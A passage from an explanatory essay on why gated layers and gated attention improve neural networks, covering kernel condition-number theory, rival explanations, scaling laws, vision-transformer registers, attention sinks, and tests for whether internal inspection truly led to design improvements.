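| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 billion | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 billion | 0.51 | 0.46 |

A developer who compared only the smallest networks would choose A, which is the worse choice at larger sizes. Training the two middle sizes as well would let the developer see B catching up, at a small fraction of the cost of training the largest.

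The last precaution is to set aside some examples that play no part in choosing the design. Suppose a hospital's developers compare twenty designs for their pneumonia network on 1,000 X-rays, and every design has a true accuracy of 90%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the designs make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will score about 91.8% on average. Its average score on fresh images will be 90%, so the developers should report its score on those. The published comparisons of gated layers do not fully take this precaution. For the language tasks that followed the main training, Shazeer reported the best score that each network reached at any point on the development data. This raises every design's score, though probably by similar amounts.

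Programs can carry out the whole selection of an architecture. An evolutionary search trains a population of designs, discards the worst, randomly changes copies of the best and repeats the process. In 2019, one such search started from the standard transformer and produced the Evolved Transformer. When Fedus and colleagues retested it, its final loss was 1.863, worse than the standard transformer's 1.838. The Evolved Transformer used about a tenth less computation but took longer per training step. It scored higher than the standard transformer on a collection of language-understanding tasks but much lower on writing summaries.

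A search like this makes luck a bigger problem, since the luckiest of 1,000 equally good X-ray designs would score about 93%. It also leaves a complete record of why it picked the winner, but no explanation of why the winner works. One search from 2019 is weak evidence of what current AI systems could find, but the same retest would be a good way to judge their designs.

### What one trained network cannot show

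Ge and colleagues showed that experiments on a trained network can be badly misleading about why its design works. A researcher could disable part of the gate, see the loss rise, and wrongly conclude that this part is what makes the design good.

Ge and colleagues studied the gate in SwiGLU, which is φ(g) = g·σ(g), where σ is the sigmoid. When g is large and positive, φ(g) is almost equal to g, so the gate can open as wide as the network's weights allow. They call this the open positive tail. To study it, they trained small language models with this gate, then interfered with the tail during testing.

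| Change to a trained SwiGLU model | Rise in loss, 9 million parameters | Rise in loss, 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the tail | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Weaken it smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Remove it | 0.40 | 0.96 |

A model trained without the tail can do almost as well as one trained with it, although these results suggest that the tail is essential, and more so in the larger model. Ge and colleagues also trained models with a replacement gate, MemGLU, which is a multiple of tanh(g)/cosh(g). It peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. In the 30-million-parameter models, the final loss was 3.558 with this gate and 3.554 with the usual one. Removing the tail after training had done more than 200 times as much damage as leaving it out from the start.

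The two kinds of model used their gates differently. In the larger SwiGLU models, values of g beyond 0.88 supplied 51% of the gate's output, measured by the sum of squares. In the MemGLU models they supplied 8%, although such values were almost as common. Ge and colleagues infer that training adapts the rest of the network to whatever gate it has. Disabling a part of a trained network therefore shows how much that network relies on it, but researchers have to train a network without the part to find out whether the design needs it.

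These models are tiny by current standards, and Ge and colleagues trained each kind only three times at each size. MemGLU was better in all three pairs of runs at the smaller size and worse in all three at the larger one, by about 0.1% each time. The ranking could really change with size, but two equally good designs would give three results in the same direction a quarter of the time. Either way, developers have little reason to switch, because the version tested trained about 10% more slowly and used 19% more memory.

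### An explanation from the speed of training

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason for the advantage of gates. The argument begins with how training on one example affects the output for another.

Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the network's output for input x, one for each weight. The neural tangent kernel K compares these lists for every pair of examples:

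K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Each entry is the sum of the position-by-position products of the two lists. If the entry is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises the output for x′. This helps when both outputs are too low, but when one is too low and the other too high, each correction partly undoes the other.

Suppose there are two examples, and K is 1 for each with itself and 0.8 for the pair. An error that both examples share shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. An error with opposite signs in the two examples shrinks at a rate of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. These rates are the eigenvalues of K, and the condition number κ is the largest divided by the smallest:

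κ = 1.8/0.2 = 9

A high condition number means that training corrects some errors quickly and others very slowly. Raising the learning rate to speed up the slow corrections would make the fast ones overshoot.

A gate changes K in a simple way. In an ordinary layer, the slope of the output with respect to a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's own value, φ(w · x). In a gated layer it is (p · x)φ(w · x), so each product in K gains an extra factor of (p · x)(p · x′). The starting weights p are random, with a variance of 1/d for an input of d numbers, and over many units the extra factor averages out to x · x′/d. The slopes with respect to the gate's weights w gain the same factor, and those with respect to p make a negligible difference in a very wide network. If X is the table of all the training inputs, with one example in each row, the result is

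K_gated ≈ K ⊙ (XXᵀ/d),

where XXᵀ/d is the table of x · x′/d for every pair of examples.

If x · x′/d is also 1 between each example and itself and 0.8 between the two examples, the gate changes the 0.8 in K to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The eigenvalues become 1.64 and 0.36, and κ falls from 9 to 4.6. The examples interfere less with each other, so training can correct the errors on them more independently.

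Each training step multiplies an error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. In this example, η is 0.1, and the shared error initially contributes 9 to the loss and the opposite error contributes 1.

| Training steps | Loss without a gate | Loss with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 7.01 | 7.22 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

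The network without a gate leads at first, because its largest eigenvalue is larger. The gated network overtakes it once most of the remaining error is slow error. Lyu and colleagues predicted this crossing and found it in small networks, on both random data and images of handwritten digits. The crossing was less pronounced at higher learning rates, which also fits the theory.

With many examples, the effect can be much larger. An ordinary ReLU unit never gives a negative value, so any two examples overlap in K, however different they are. A million overlapping examples produce one very large eigenvalue. But for random inputs of 100 numbers, x · x′/d is typically about 0.1 in size and as often negative as positive, so multiplying by it removes most of the overlap. For n examples, Lyu and colleagues state that κ is of order n/d without a gate and n/d² with one. If n is 1,000,000 and d is 100,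 κ is 10,000 without the gate and 100 with it, ignoring constants. In the worst case, reducing the loss to 1% of its starting value takes about 4.6κ steps, so the gate would cut the number of steps from about 46,000 to 460.

These figures illustrate the argument and are not predictions for a real network. The estimates in the paper's proof sketch seem to multiply out to n and n/d instead, which would be 1,000,000 and 10,000 here. With either set of figures, gating lowers κ by a factor of d.

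### How far the explanation reaches

The proof covers two-layer networks with inputs drawn at random from a normal distribution, in the kernel regime, where the network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training. A working language model meets none of these conditions. The kernel regime is the most serious limitation because a network in it does not learn features, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Its hidden units respond to an input at the end of training much as they did at the start, so it would never develop features such as a signal for an opening quotation mark.

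Lyu and colleagues partly make up for this with measurements. When they added gates to a vision transformer and to GPT-2, an early language model, the condition number κ fell in both, so the effect on κ is not confined to the simplified case. The lower κ may not be why the loss fell faster, though, because the gates also changed other things.

A network's loss on new data is its training loss plus the generalization gap, the amount by which it does worse on new data than on its training data. Lyu and colleagues also asked whether gates reduce the training loss or the gap. They compared gated and ungated networks at the same training loss, using two kinds of image model and GPT-2. The gaps were almost indistinguishable, and not significantly different in a statistical test. Changing the training algorithm from plain gradient descent to AdamW, a popular alternative, had a much clearer effect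 on the gap. They conclude that gates mainly make training faster.

If speed is the whole advantage, an ungated network should catch up when it trains for longer. As a rough check, the lead of GEGLU over the ReLU layer in Shazeer's runs shrank from 0.055 to 0.044 as training became eight times longer. In the main experiments of Fedus and colleagues, it shrank from 0.052 to 0.046. This fits the theory, but the decline is slow, and the runs are too short to show whether the lead would ever disappear. Each doubling of the training steps lowered the loss of Shazeer's ReLU network by about 0.107 on average. If that had continued, the network would have needed about a third more steps to match GEGLU's final loss. Even if the advantage is only speed, it is worth having for a developer who pays for every step.

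### Rival explanations

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, proposes that gated networks are better at representing curves. With a single input x, a ReLU unit gives a straight line wherever it is switched on, so a layer of such units gives a line with bends in it. A gated unit that is switched on gives

(Gx + g)(Ux + u) = GUx² + (Gu + gU)x + gu,

which is a curve. A layer of gated units therefore consists of pieces of parabola.

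One gated unit with G = U = 1 and no constants can compute x² exactly for x between 0 and 1. Approximating the curve with ten straight pieces, each meeting it at both ends, gives an error of up to 0.0025. Twenty pieces reduce this to 0.0006, a quarter as much. For smooth curves in general, Queiruga shows that doubling the number of units can divide the error by four in an ordinary layer and by eight in a gated one, so the error can fall as P⁻² and P⁻³ respectively, where P is the number of parameters. When he trained networks with up to 50 units on one such curve, the measured exponents were −2.18 and −3.12, close to the theory.

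The advantage was less consistent on harder problems. On measurements of noise from aircraft wings, doubling the number of parameters reduced the error by about 16% in an ordinary network and 24% in a gated one. On California house prices, it reduced the error by about 6% in both networks. Queiruga acknowledges that the function a language model has to compute may not be smooth enough to benefit, and that ordinary training may not find the solutions he constructs. For the test on a single curve, he used Newton's method, which is more exact than the methods used to train large networks.

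He also tried a bolder test, multiplying three factors instead of two. The theory suggested an exponent of −4, and he measured about −3.5. The new unit improved on the gate, but by less than he had hoped.

*GmNet* (2025) gives a third explanation, for image networks. Neural networks tend to learn broad shapes before fine detail such as edges and textures, and small networks may never learn the detail well. Multiplication can create finer patterns from coarser ones. For example, multiplying a wave with 3 cycles across an image by one with 5 produces waves with 2 and 8 cycles. *GmNet* hypothesizes that the multiplication in gates corrects the network's bias toward coarse patterns.

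All three explanations depend on the multiplication, so they could all be partly right. The results for MemGLU fit this, because its gate has a very different shape but still multiplies. The gate with no activation function is harder to explain with Queiruga's account. In a single layer, it can produce only one parabola, with no joints between pieces, yet it achieved two-thirds of the best gain in Shazeer's experiments and about four-fifths in those of Fedus and colleagues. A deep network can build more complicated curves by stacking such layers, so this is evidence against only the simplest version of his account.

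Researchers could test these explanations by training gated and ungated networks of several sizes until the loss stops falling. If the gate only speeds up training, both kinds should reach the same loss. If it helps to represent curves, the gated networks should finish with a lower loss, and the gap should grow in proportion to network size. If the third explanation is right, blurring out the fine detail in images should remove most of the gain on them. Until somebody runs such experiments on large models, developers will have much better evidence that the gate works than they have for any explanation of why.

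### Why training resists explanation

This difficulty extends beyond gates. Learning opacity, the lack of what Lipton called algorithmic transparency, affects everything about a network that depends on how it was trained. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that the training process itself causes this opacity. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but they often cannot predict even roughly what a change to the training would do without running it.

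One cause is sensitivity to the starting point. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten repetitions, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. In neural networks, how the random starting weights are drawn can matter as much. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned its task with one setting for the spread of these weights and failed to learn it with another.

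A second cause is feedback between weights during training. Take the model ŷ = abx and a single example in which x and the right answer are both 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to a is 2(ab − 1)b. When a is 0.5, this slope is −1 if b is 1 but only −0.19 if b is 0.1. So how fast a changes depends on b, and vice versa, and each step changes both. With billions of weights, nobody can write down a useful formula for the path they will follow. Researchers have to run experiments and generalize from the results, which carries the usual risks of experiments, such as designing a test that favours their own method.

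Training also depends on individual examples and their order. In one study that Stein and Raidl describe, researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the change. Training on the altered set changed the network's answers for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl think that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because a network without these properties would no longer learn in the same way. If it ignored its data, for example, it could not learn at all. This argument is convincing for the exact path of the weights but weaker for broader questions, such as how fast the loss will fall. A biologist cannot predict which rabbit a fox will catch but may be able to describe how the two populations rise and fall. Stein and Raidl use a similar example and suggest that finding the right level of detail may be a promising approach.

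### Regularities that hold across networks

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They agree that training is complicated but argue that a theory of it is emerging, and that this theory will resemble the parts of physics that describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule.

Their best-known evidence is scaling laws. Within a family of designs, the loss falls predictably as the network, the training data and the amount of computation grow. Queiruga quotes a common form of the law for a network with P parameters and D training examples:

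L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other constants come from fitting the formula to smaller networks. Design A in the earlier table follows such a law, with α ≈ 0.097. A developer who had trained only the three smallest versions could predict an excess loss of 0.51 for the fourth and decide whether training it was worth the money.

Scaling laws forecast a network's performance and can show that one architecture improves faster than another, but they do not yet explain why. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the power laws, but no theory can reliably predict α and β for a realistic network from its design and data.

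Hyperparameter transfer is a case where theory has already changed practice. The best learning rate usually depends on the width of the network, and searching for it again in a very large network would take too much computation. Researchers studied what happens as the width grows without limit, and worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that the network keeps learning features. For example, if a layer's learning rate has to fall in inverse proportion to width, a rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.01 × 256/8,192 ≈ 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. Developers can then tune a small network and use the scaled settings in a large one. Because tuning takes less computation, they can also tune every candidate and compare them fairly. Simon and colleagues add that the theory applies to infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at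 ordinary widths.

Another regularity links the learning rate, η, to the curvature of the loss. If the loss has upward curvature λ in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is −1 when λ = 20, which is 2/η, and above that the steps overshoot by more each time. When researchers train on all the data at once, λ often rises to about 2/η and stays there while the loss keeps falling. Researchers can now explain why λ stays there, but they can't fully explain why it rises.

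Simon and colleagues also collect evidence that different architectures end up alike. Researchers long debated whether transformers or convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, were better for vision. They found that the two perform similarly when given the same computation, data and training methods. Two kinds of image generator with different architectures also produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If this is common, some of the performance that people attribute to an architecture comes from the data and the training budget, so those are the first things to look at when explaining why a famous model is so good.

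Sceptics object that people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one, and that the networks theorists can analyse are very primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the facts to be explained were discovered only recently, and that experiments are now quick and exact. They accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but hope that theories of separate parts will be useful sooner. They admit that theory still plays little role in everyday practice, where developers find most improvements by trial and error. They list gated layers among the innovations that a better theory might explain.

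The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Stein and Raidl are mostly concerned with the details of training and Simon and colleagues with averages. Averages are usually enough for choosing an architecture, because an engineer wants the design with the lowest loss for the money and doesn't need to know the exact path of each weight. But whether a hospital's own copy of a pneumonia network relies on the lungs or on a metal marker can depend on the random seed. A law about average loss would not settle this, so the hospital still has to test the copy it means to use.

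## Using what is found inside a network to improve its design

Most improvements to an architecture come from trial and error, but developers sometimes look inside a trained network, see a fault and change the design to remove it. More often they find the improvement first and look inside afterwards to explain it. An inspection can also produce a convincing explanation that leads to no improvement. A paper may present the finding and the improvement together, so a reader has to work out which came first and whether one caused the other.

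### Pictures of AlexNet's filters

AlexNet is the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, pictured what a network's filters respond to. They kept one activation in a layer, set the others to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. The pictures showed two faults. The filters in the first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer contained false patterns, which arise when a large stride samples the image too thinly.

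Zeiler and Fergus reduced the width of AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. On 50,000 validation images, the right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses 16.5% of the time, down from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet, or about 800 fewer mistakes.

The pictures prompted the change, but the experiment doesn't show why it worked. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the stride together, and their network also had full connections in three later layers where AlexNet had partial ones. Halving the stride also means that each filter is applied at four times as many positions, so it needs about 4 × 49/121 = 1.6 times as many multiplications despite being smaller. The extra computation alone might have helped, since the error fell again, to 16.0%, when they enlarged three of the middle layers without any guidance from pictures.

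Interpreting such pictures is also subjective. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation of the approach, because the people who interpret them typically invented the method.

### Spare tokens for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token, which its layers update. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that about 2% of the tokens in a model called DINOv2 became roughly ten times as large as the rest. Most of these tokens represented patches of plain background.

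To find out what the large tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token but only 22.8% of the time from a large one. Large tokens were much better for identifying the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a classifier was right 79.1% of the time with a large token and 17.1% with a normal one. The researchers concluded that the network was discarding the contents of uninformative patches and using their tokens to store information about the whole image.

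If this explanation is right, extra tokens that belong to no patch should provide the storage the network needs, and the large tokens should disappear from the image. The researchers trained three kinds of vision transformer with four such "registers", and the large tokens disappeared in all three. Others had already added memory tokens to translation models, but inspecting the network gave the researchers a reason to try them on images.

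The benefits were uneven. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that uses DINOv2's features to locate objects without labels improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one data set. The same method's score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, when it used features from OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues gave stronger evidence about the cause by tracing the large tokens in OpenCLIP to a handful of hidden units. They then added a blank token to the input and moved these units' activity there, which cleared the large tokens from the image without retraining. Changing random units had little effect. In DINOv2, the same edit raised the score for labelling every pixel of an image from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as a model trained with registers. When they switched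 the units off instead, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, so the network needs the large tokens, but they cause harm when they are among the image's own tokens.

A later replication supports the fix more than it supports the original account of the problem. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv2 models with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate at each of four sizes. But they also found large tokens in small models, whereas Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large models. In two designs that process an image at several scales, the large tokens held different kinds of information. It remains unclear why the large tokens arise.

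### Recall of earlier text

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Gated convolutions need less computation because they mix tokens with filters that stay the same for every text. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and found that gated convolutions still had worse perplexity than attention. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

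The researchers located the problem by sorting the models' predictions, without examining the networks' internals. Some tokens complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text but is uncommon in the training data, such as a surname that follows the same first name again. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for an average of 82% of the gap between the attention models and the gated convolutions. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated convolution twenty times its size.

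The gap may arise because a convolution uses a fixed filter, which cannot adapt to how far back the name was first mentioned. That distance may be 50 tokens in one text and 200 in another. If this is the cause, adding attention only for tokens that have occurred before should close most of the gap. Arora and colleagues tested this by adding such attention to three layers of a simple convolutional model and, as a control, tried attention on randomly chosen tokens.

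| Model | Perplexity, smaller size | Perplexity, larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 11.01 | 9.44 |
| Gated convolution | 12.90 | 11.01 |
| With attention on random tokens | 12.13 | 12.94 |
| With attention on repeated tokens | 11.06 | 9.54 |

Attention on repeated tokens closed 97% of the gap at the smaller size and 94% at the larger one. Attention on random tokens closed 41% at the smaller size and made the larger model worse. The comparison at the smaller size favours the hybrid, which had 162 million parameters against the attention model's 125 million, but at the larger size the two had almost the same number of parameters.

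*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, 2025) compared transformers with state-space models, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text as they process it. In both, retrieval depended on a few heads working in pairs. In a list of prices with one item per line, a "gather" head collects each item and its price at the line break, and an "aggregate" head searches the line breaks for the item needed.

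Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, based a design on this finding. They disabled each of the 512 attention heads in a one-billion-parameter language model, one at a time, and measured how much its retrieval worsened. They kept the ten most important heads, replaced the others with state-space components, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original. On retrieval-heavy tasks, the hybrid scored 95% of the original's average, compared with 49% for a version with no attention heads. Versions that kept 96 heads in regularly spaced layers scored between 82% and 96%, depending on which layers they included.

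The method also worked on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Bick and colleagues tested nothing above 3 billion. The five- to sixfold reduction in memory use that they highlight, relative to comparable hybrids, also depends on shrinking the state-space summary. In a test with 20 attention heads, shrinking it lowered the score on retrieval-heavy tasks from 96% to 90% of the original model's score.

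### Why the first token draws attention

In these examples, the researchers had an explanation before they changed the design. Researchers developed gated attention in language models more by trial and error, and the explanation for it depends on how an attention head divides attention among tokens.

For the current token, the head computes a list of numbers called a query. For that token and each earlier one, it computes a key and a value. Multiplying the query by a key gives a score s, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

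wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If none of the tokens is relevant and the scores fall to −8, −9 and −10, the weights stay the same, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token a low weight.

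Many attention heads in trained models put much of their attention weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and a common explanation is that the first token absorbs attention that a head does not need to give to other tokens. In a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

### Thirty ways to add a gate

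Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of modifying attention, most of them gates. The idea of a gate was not new. Other kinds of network had used gates for decades, and in 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues had found that gates in attention reduced extreme concentrations of attention in smaller models. The most successful version multiplies a head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

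Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X represents the current token, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid. If a head's output is (4, −2) and the gate is (0.1, 0.5), the result is (0.4, −1). The gate's numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a head can contribute almost nothing when its output isn't useful.

The main comparison used versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. Only about 2.5 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, because the model consists partly of "experts", blocks of hidden units that it switches on as needed.

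| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| More key and value heads | 50 | 5.979 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 |
| Gate after attention, for each number | 201 | 5.761 |
| Gate after attention, one per head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
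| Gate after the layer's final matrix | 100 | 6.017 |

The extra parameters can't explain the gain. The gate and the extra query heads each added 201 million parameters, but the gate lowered perplexity by 0.265 and the query heads by only 0.073. Using a single gate for each head achieved 88% of the full gain with 1.6 million extra parameters, about 0.01% of the model.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the gate in models with 1.7 billion parameters, all of them active at once, and narrowed the hidden layers to keep the parameter counts equal with and without the gate. The gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion training tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 in a run of 3.5 trillion. The gains were smaller than in the main comparison, but the gate helped in every setting the researchers tried and added less than 2% to the running time.

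### Testing the explanations

Qiu and colleagues explain the gain partly by non-linearity. A head multiplies its input by one matrix to get the values, then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another to get its contribution to the layer's output. With no activation function between them, the two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix, which is restricted because its output can depend on only the 128 numbers computed within the head. Putting a non-linear gate between the two matrices lets the head compute more complicated functions.

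If this is right, a gate placed after both matrices should have no effect, and it had almost none (6.017). Other non-linear operations between the matrices should help, and both rescaling each head's output to a standard size (5.847, with almost no extra parameters) and applying a plain activation function (5.975) did. But adding a purely linear function of the current token at the same point gave 5.882, a bigger improvement than the activation function, so non-linearity cannot be the only thing that helps there.

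Their other explanation is sparsity. Most of the gate's values are close to zero, so for any given token it blocks most of what the heads have collected. To test this, the researchers trained gates that were less able to close or to respond to the current token.

| Gate | Average gate value | First token's share of attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| For each number | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
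| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 is still non-linear but cannot close. It lowered perplexity by 0.126, a little under half of the full gain, which suggests that the ability to close accounts for much of the rest. Gates in the table with lower average values also tended to give lower perplexity.

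The disappearance of the attention sink is a poorer explanation. The model with a gate shared by all heads still put 30.1% of its attention on the first token, but its perplexity was almost as low as that of the model with one gate per head, which had almost no sink. For ordinary text, losing the sink may be mostly a side effect.

Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without the gate to handle 32,000 tokens, and their scores on a test of long texts were almost equal, at 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without. When the researchers extended the models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they represent position, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that ungated models rely on sinks that don't adapt to this change, though they offer no rigorous theory. Extending the model with the shared gate would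 help test this explanation, because that model has most of the gate's other benefits but keeps much of the sink.

### Explanations that led to no improvement

From the same experiments, Qiu and colleagues concluded that large activations are not the only cause of unstable training. Ungated models broke down at high learning rates that gated ones tolerated. The ungated model had activations of around 1,050, compared with 94 in the gated one, and very large numbers cause rounding errors, which could have explained the breakdowns. But training still failed when the researchers capped the outputs of each layer at 300, and then at 100.

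Letting a classifier read a network's registers made little difference to its accuracy, even though registers hold information about the whole image. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained such classifiers for three sizes of DINOv2. Accuracy fell by about 0.15 percentage points for two sizes and rose by 0.12 for the largest, probably because the registers repeat what another token already holds. In OpenCLIP, adding registers removed the large tokens, as the theory predicted, but the model became no better at locating objects. In both cases the researchers had described the network correctly, but what they described was not limiting its performance.

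### Are attention sinks harmful?

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether to remove attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) warns that sinks can make a model use its context less effectively. It traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, and disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But sinks also occur in models that lack one or another of these components, so a repair designed for GPT-2 may not work in other models.

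Other researchers think sinks are useful. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) treats them as a way to switch a head off and to stop the representations of different tokens from becoming too alike. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a model with softmax attention cannot do certain tasks without them. *Surgery* (2026) uses sinks to protect language models against harmful retraining.

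These positions can be reconciled. A head needs some way to contribute nothing, and with softmax alone it can use a sink. A gate is another way, so a gated model can work without the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) takes a similar view, and notes that replacing the softmax with a function that can return zero also removes the sink. The vision transformers fit this account too, since deleting the large tokens made the models worse but moving them did not.

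The gate's advantage is less certain for the largest models. Qiu and colleagues released their trained models for others to study, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that the evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that models now in use differ in design and context length.

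### When an internal finding deserves the credit

Zhang and colleagues hope that researchers will increasingly improve language models by understanding how they work internally. To show that an internal finding caused an improvement, researchers need more than a better score and a picture of the network's internals. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for claims about networks' internals to be falsifiable and reproducible.

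A better network will differ from a worse one in many ways, and some of the differences will look like explanations for its better performance. Suppose a researcher checks 20 independent internal properties that have nothing to do with performance, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Naming the property and its expected effect before changing the network prevents the researcher from choosing an explanation after seeing the results.

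A redesigned network needs **a control of equal size**, because otherwise the gain may come from extra parameters or computation, as it may have in the successor to AlexNet. The best controls also remove the supposed cause and leave everything else unchanged. Attention on random tokens tests the recall explanation in this way, and the gate that cannot close tests the sparsity explanation.

A design change needs testing at more than one scale. In the random-token control, the same change helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one.

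| Change | Prediction beforehand | Control | Another scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's filters | Only that removing the faults would help | None of equal cost | No |
| Registers | Large tokens will leave the image | Same model without the four extra tokens | Yes, four sizes |
| Attention on repeated tokens | It will close most of the gap | Attention on random tokens | Yes, two sizes |
| Ten retrieval heads | They will preserve retrieval | Regular layouts with 64 to 256 heads | Two models of similar size |
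| Gated attention | None for the main gain | Extra heads and experts | Yes |

By these standards, the best-supported case is attention on repeated tokens, where the crucial finding came from sorting a model's outputs and thinking about its design. Registers are the best evidence that looking inside a network helps improve its design, although their benefit depends on the model and the task. There is excellent evidence that the gate in gated attention works, and later tests support sparsity as part of the reason, but nobody found the gate by noticing that attention lacked sparsity.

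### Inspection compared with trial

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid progress of language models has come mostly from larger models, more data and more computation. Trial and error has another advantage in design, because it directly measures the performance developers want to improve. Zeiler and Fergus could enlarge some layers and see the error fall without interpreting anything, and a developer can adopt the attention gate without deciding which explanation of it is right.

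Inspecting a network is most valuable when there are too many designs to try. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten heads out of 512, and testing each choice means training a hybrid, so trying them all is impossible. Bick and colleagues ranked the heads with 512 quick tests on an existing model, then only had to train a few hybrids to decide how many heads to keep. They may have missed a better combination, because they tested heads one at a time and on one artificial task.

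Researchers who look inside a network and find nothing useful seldom write a paper about it, so it is hard to judge how often inspection leads to a better design.
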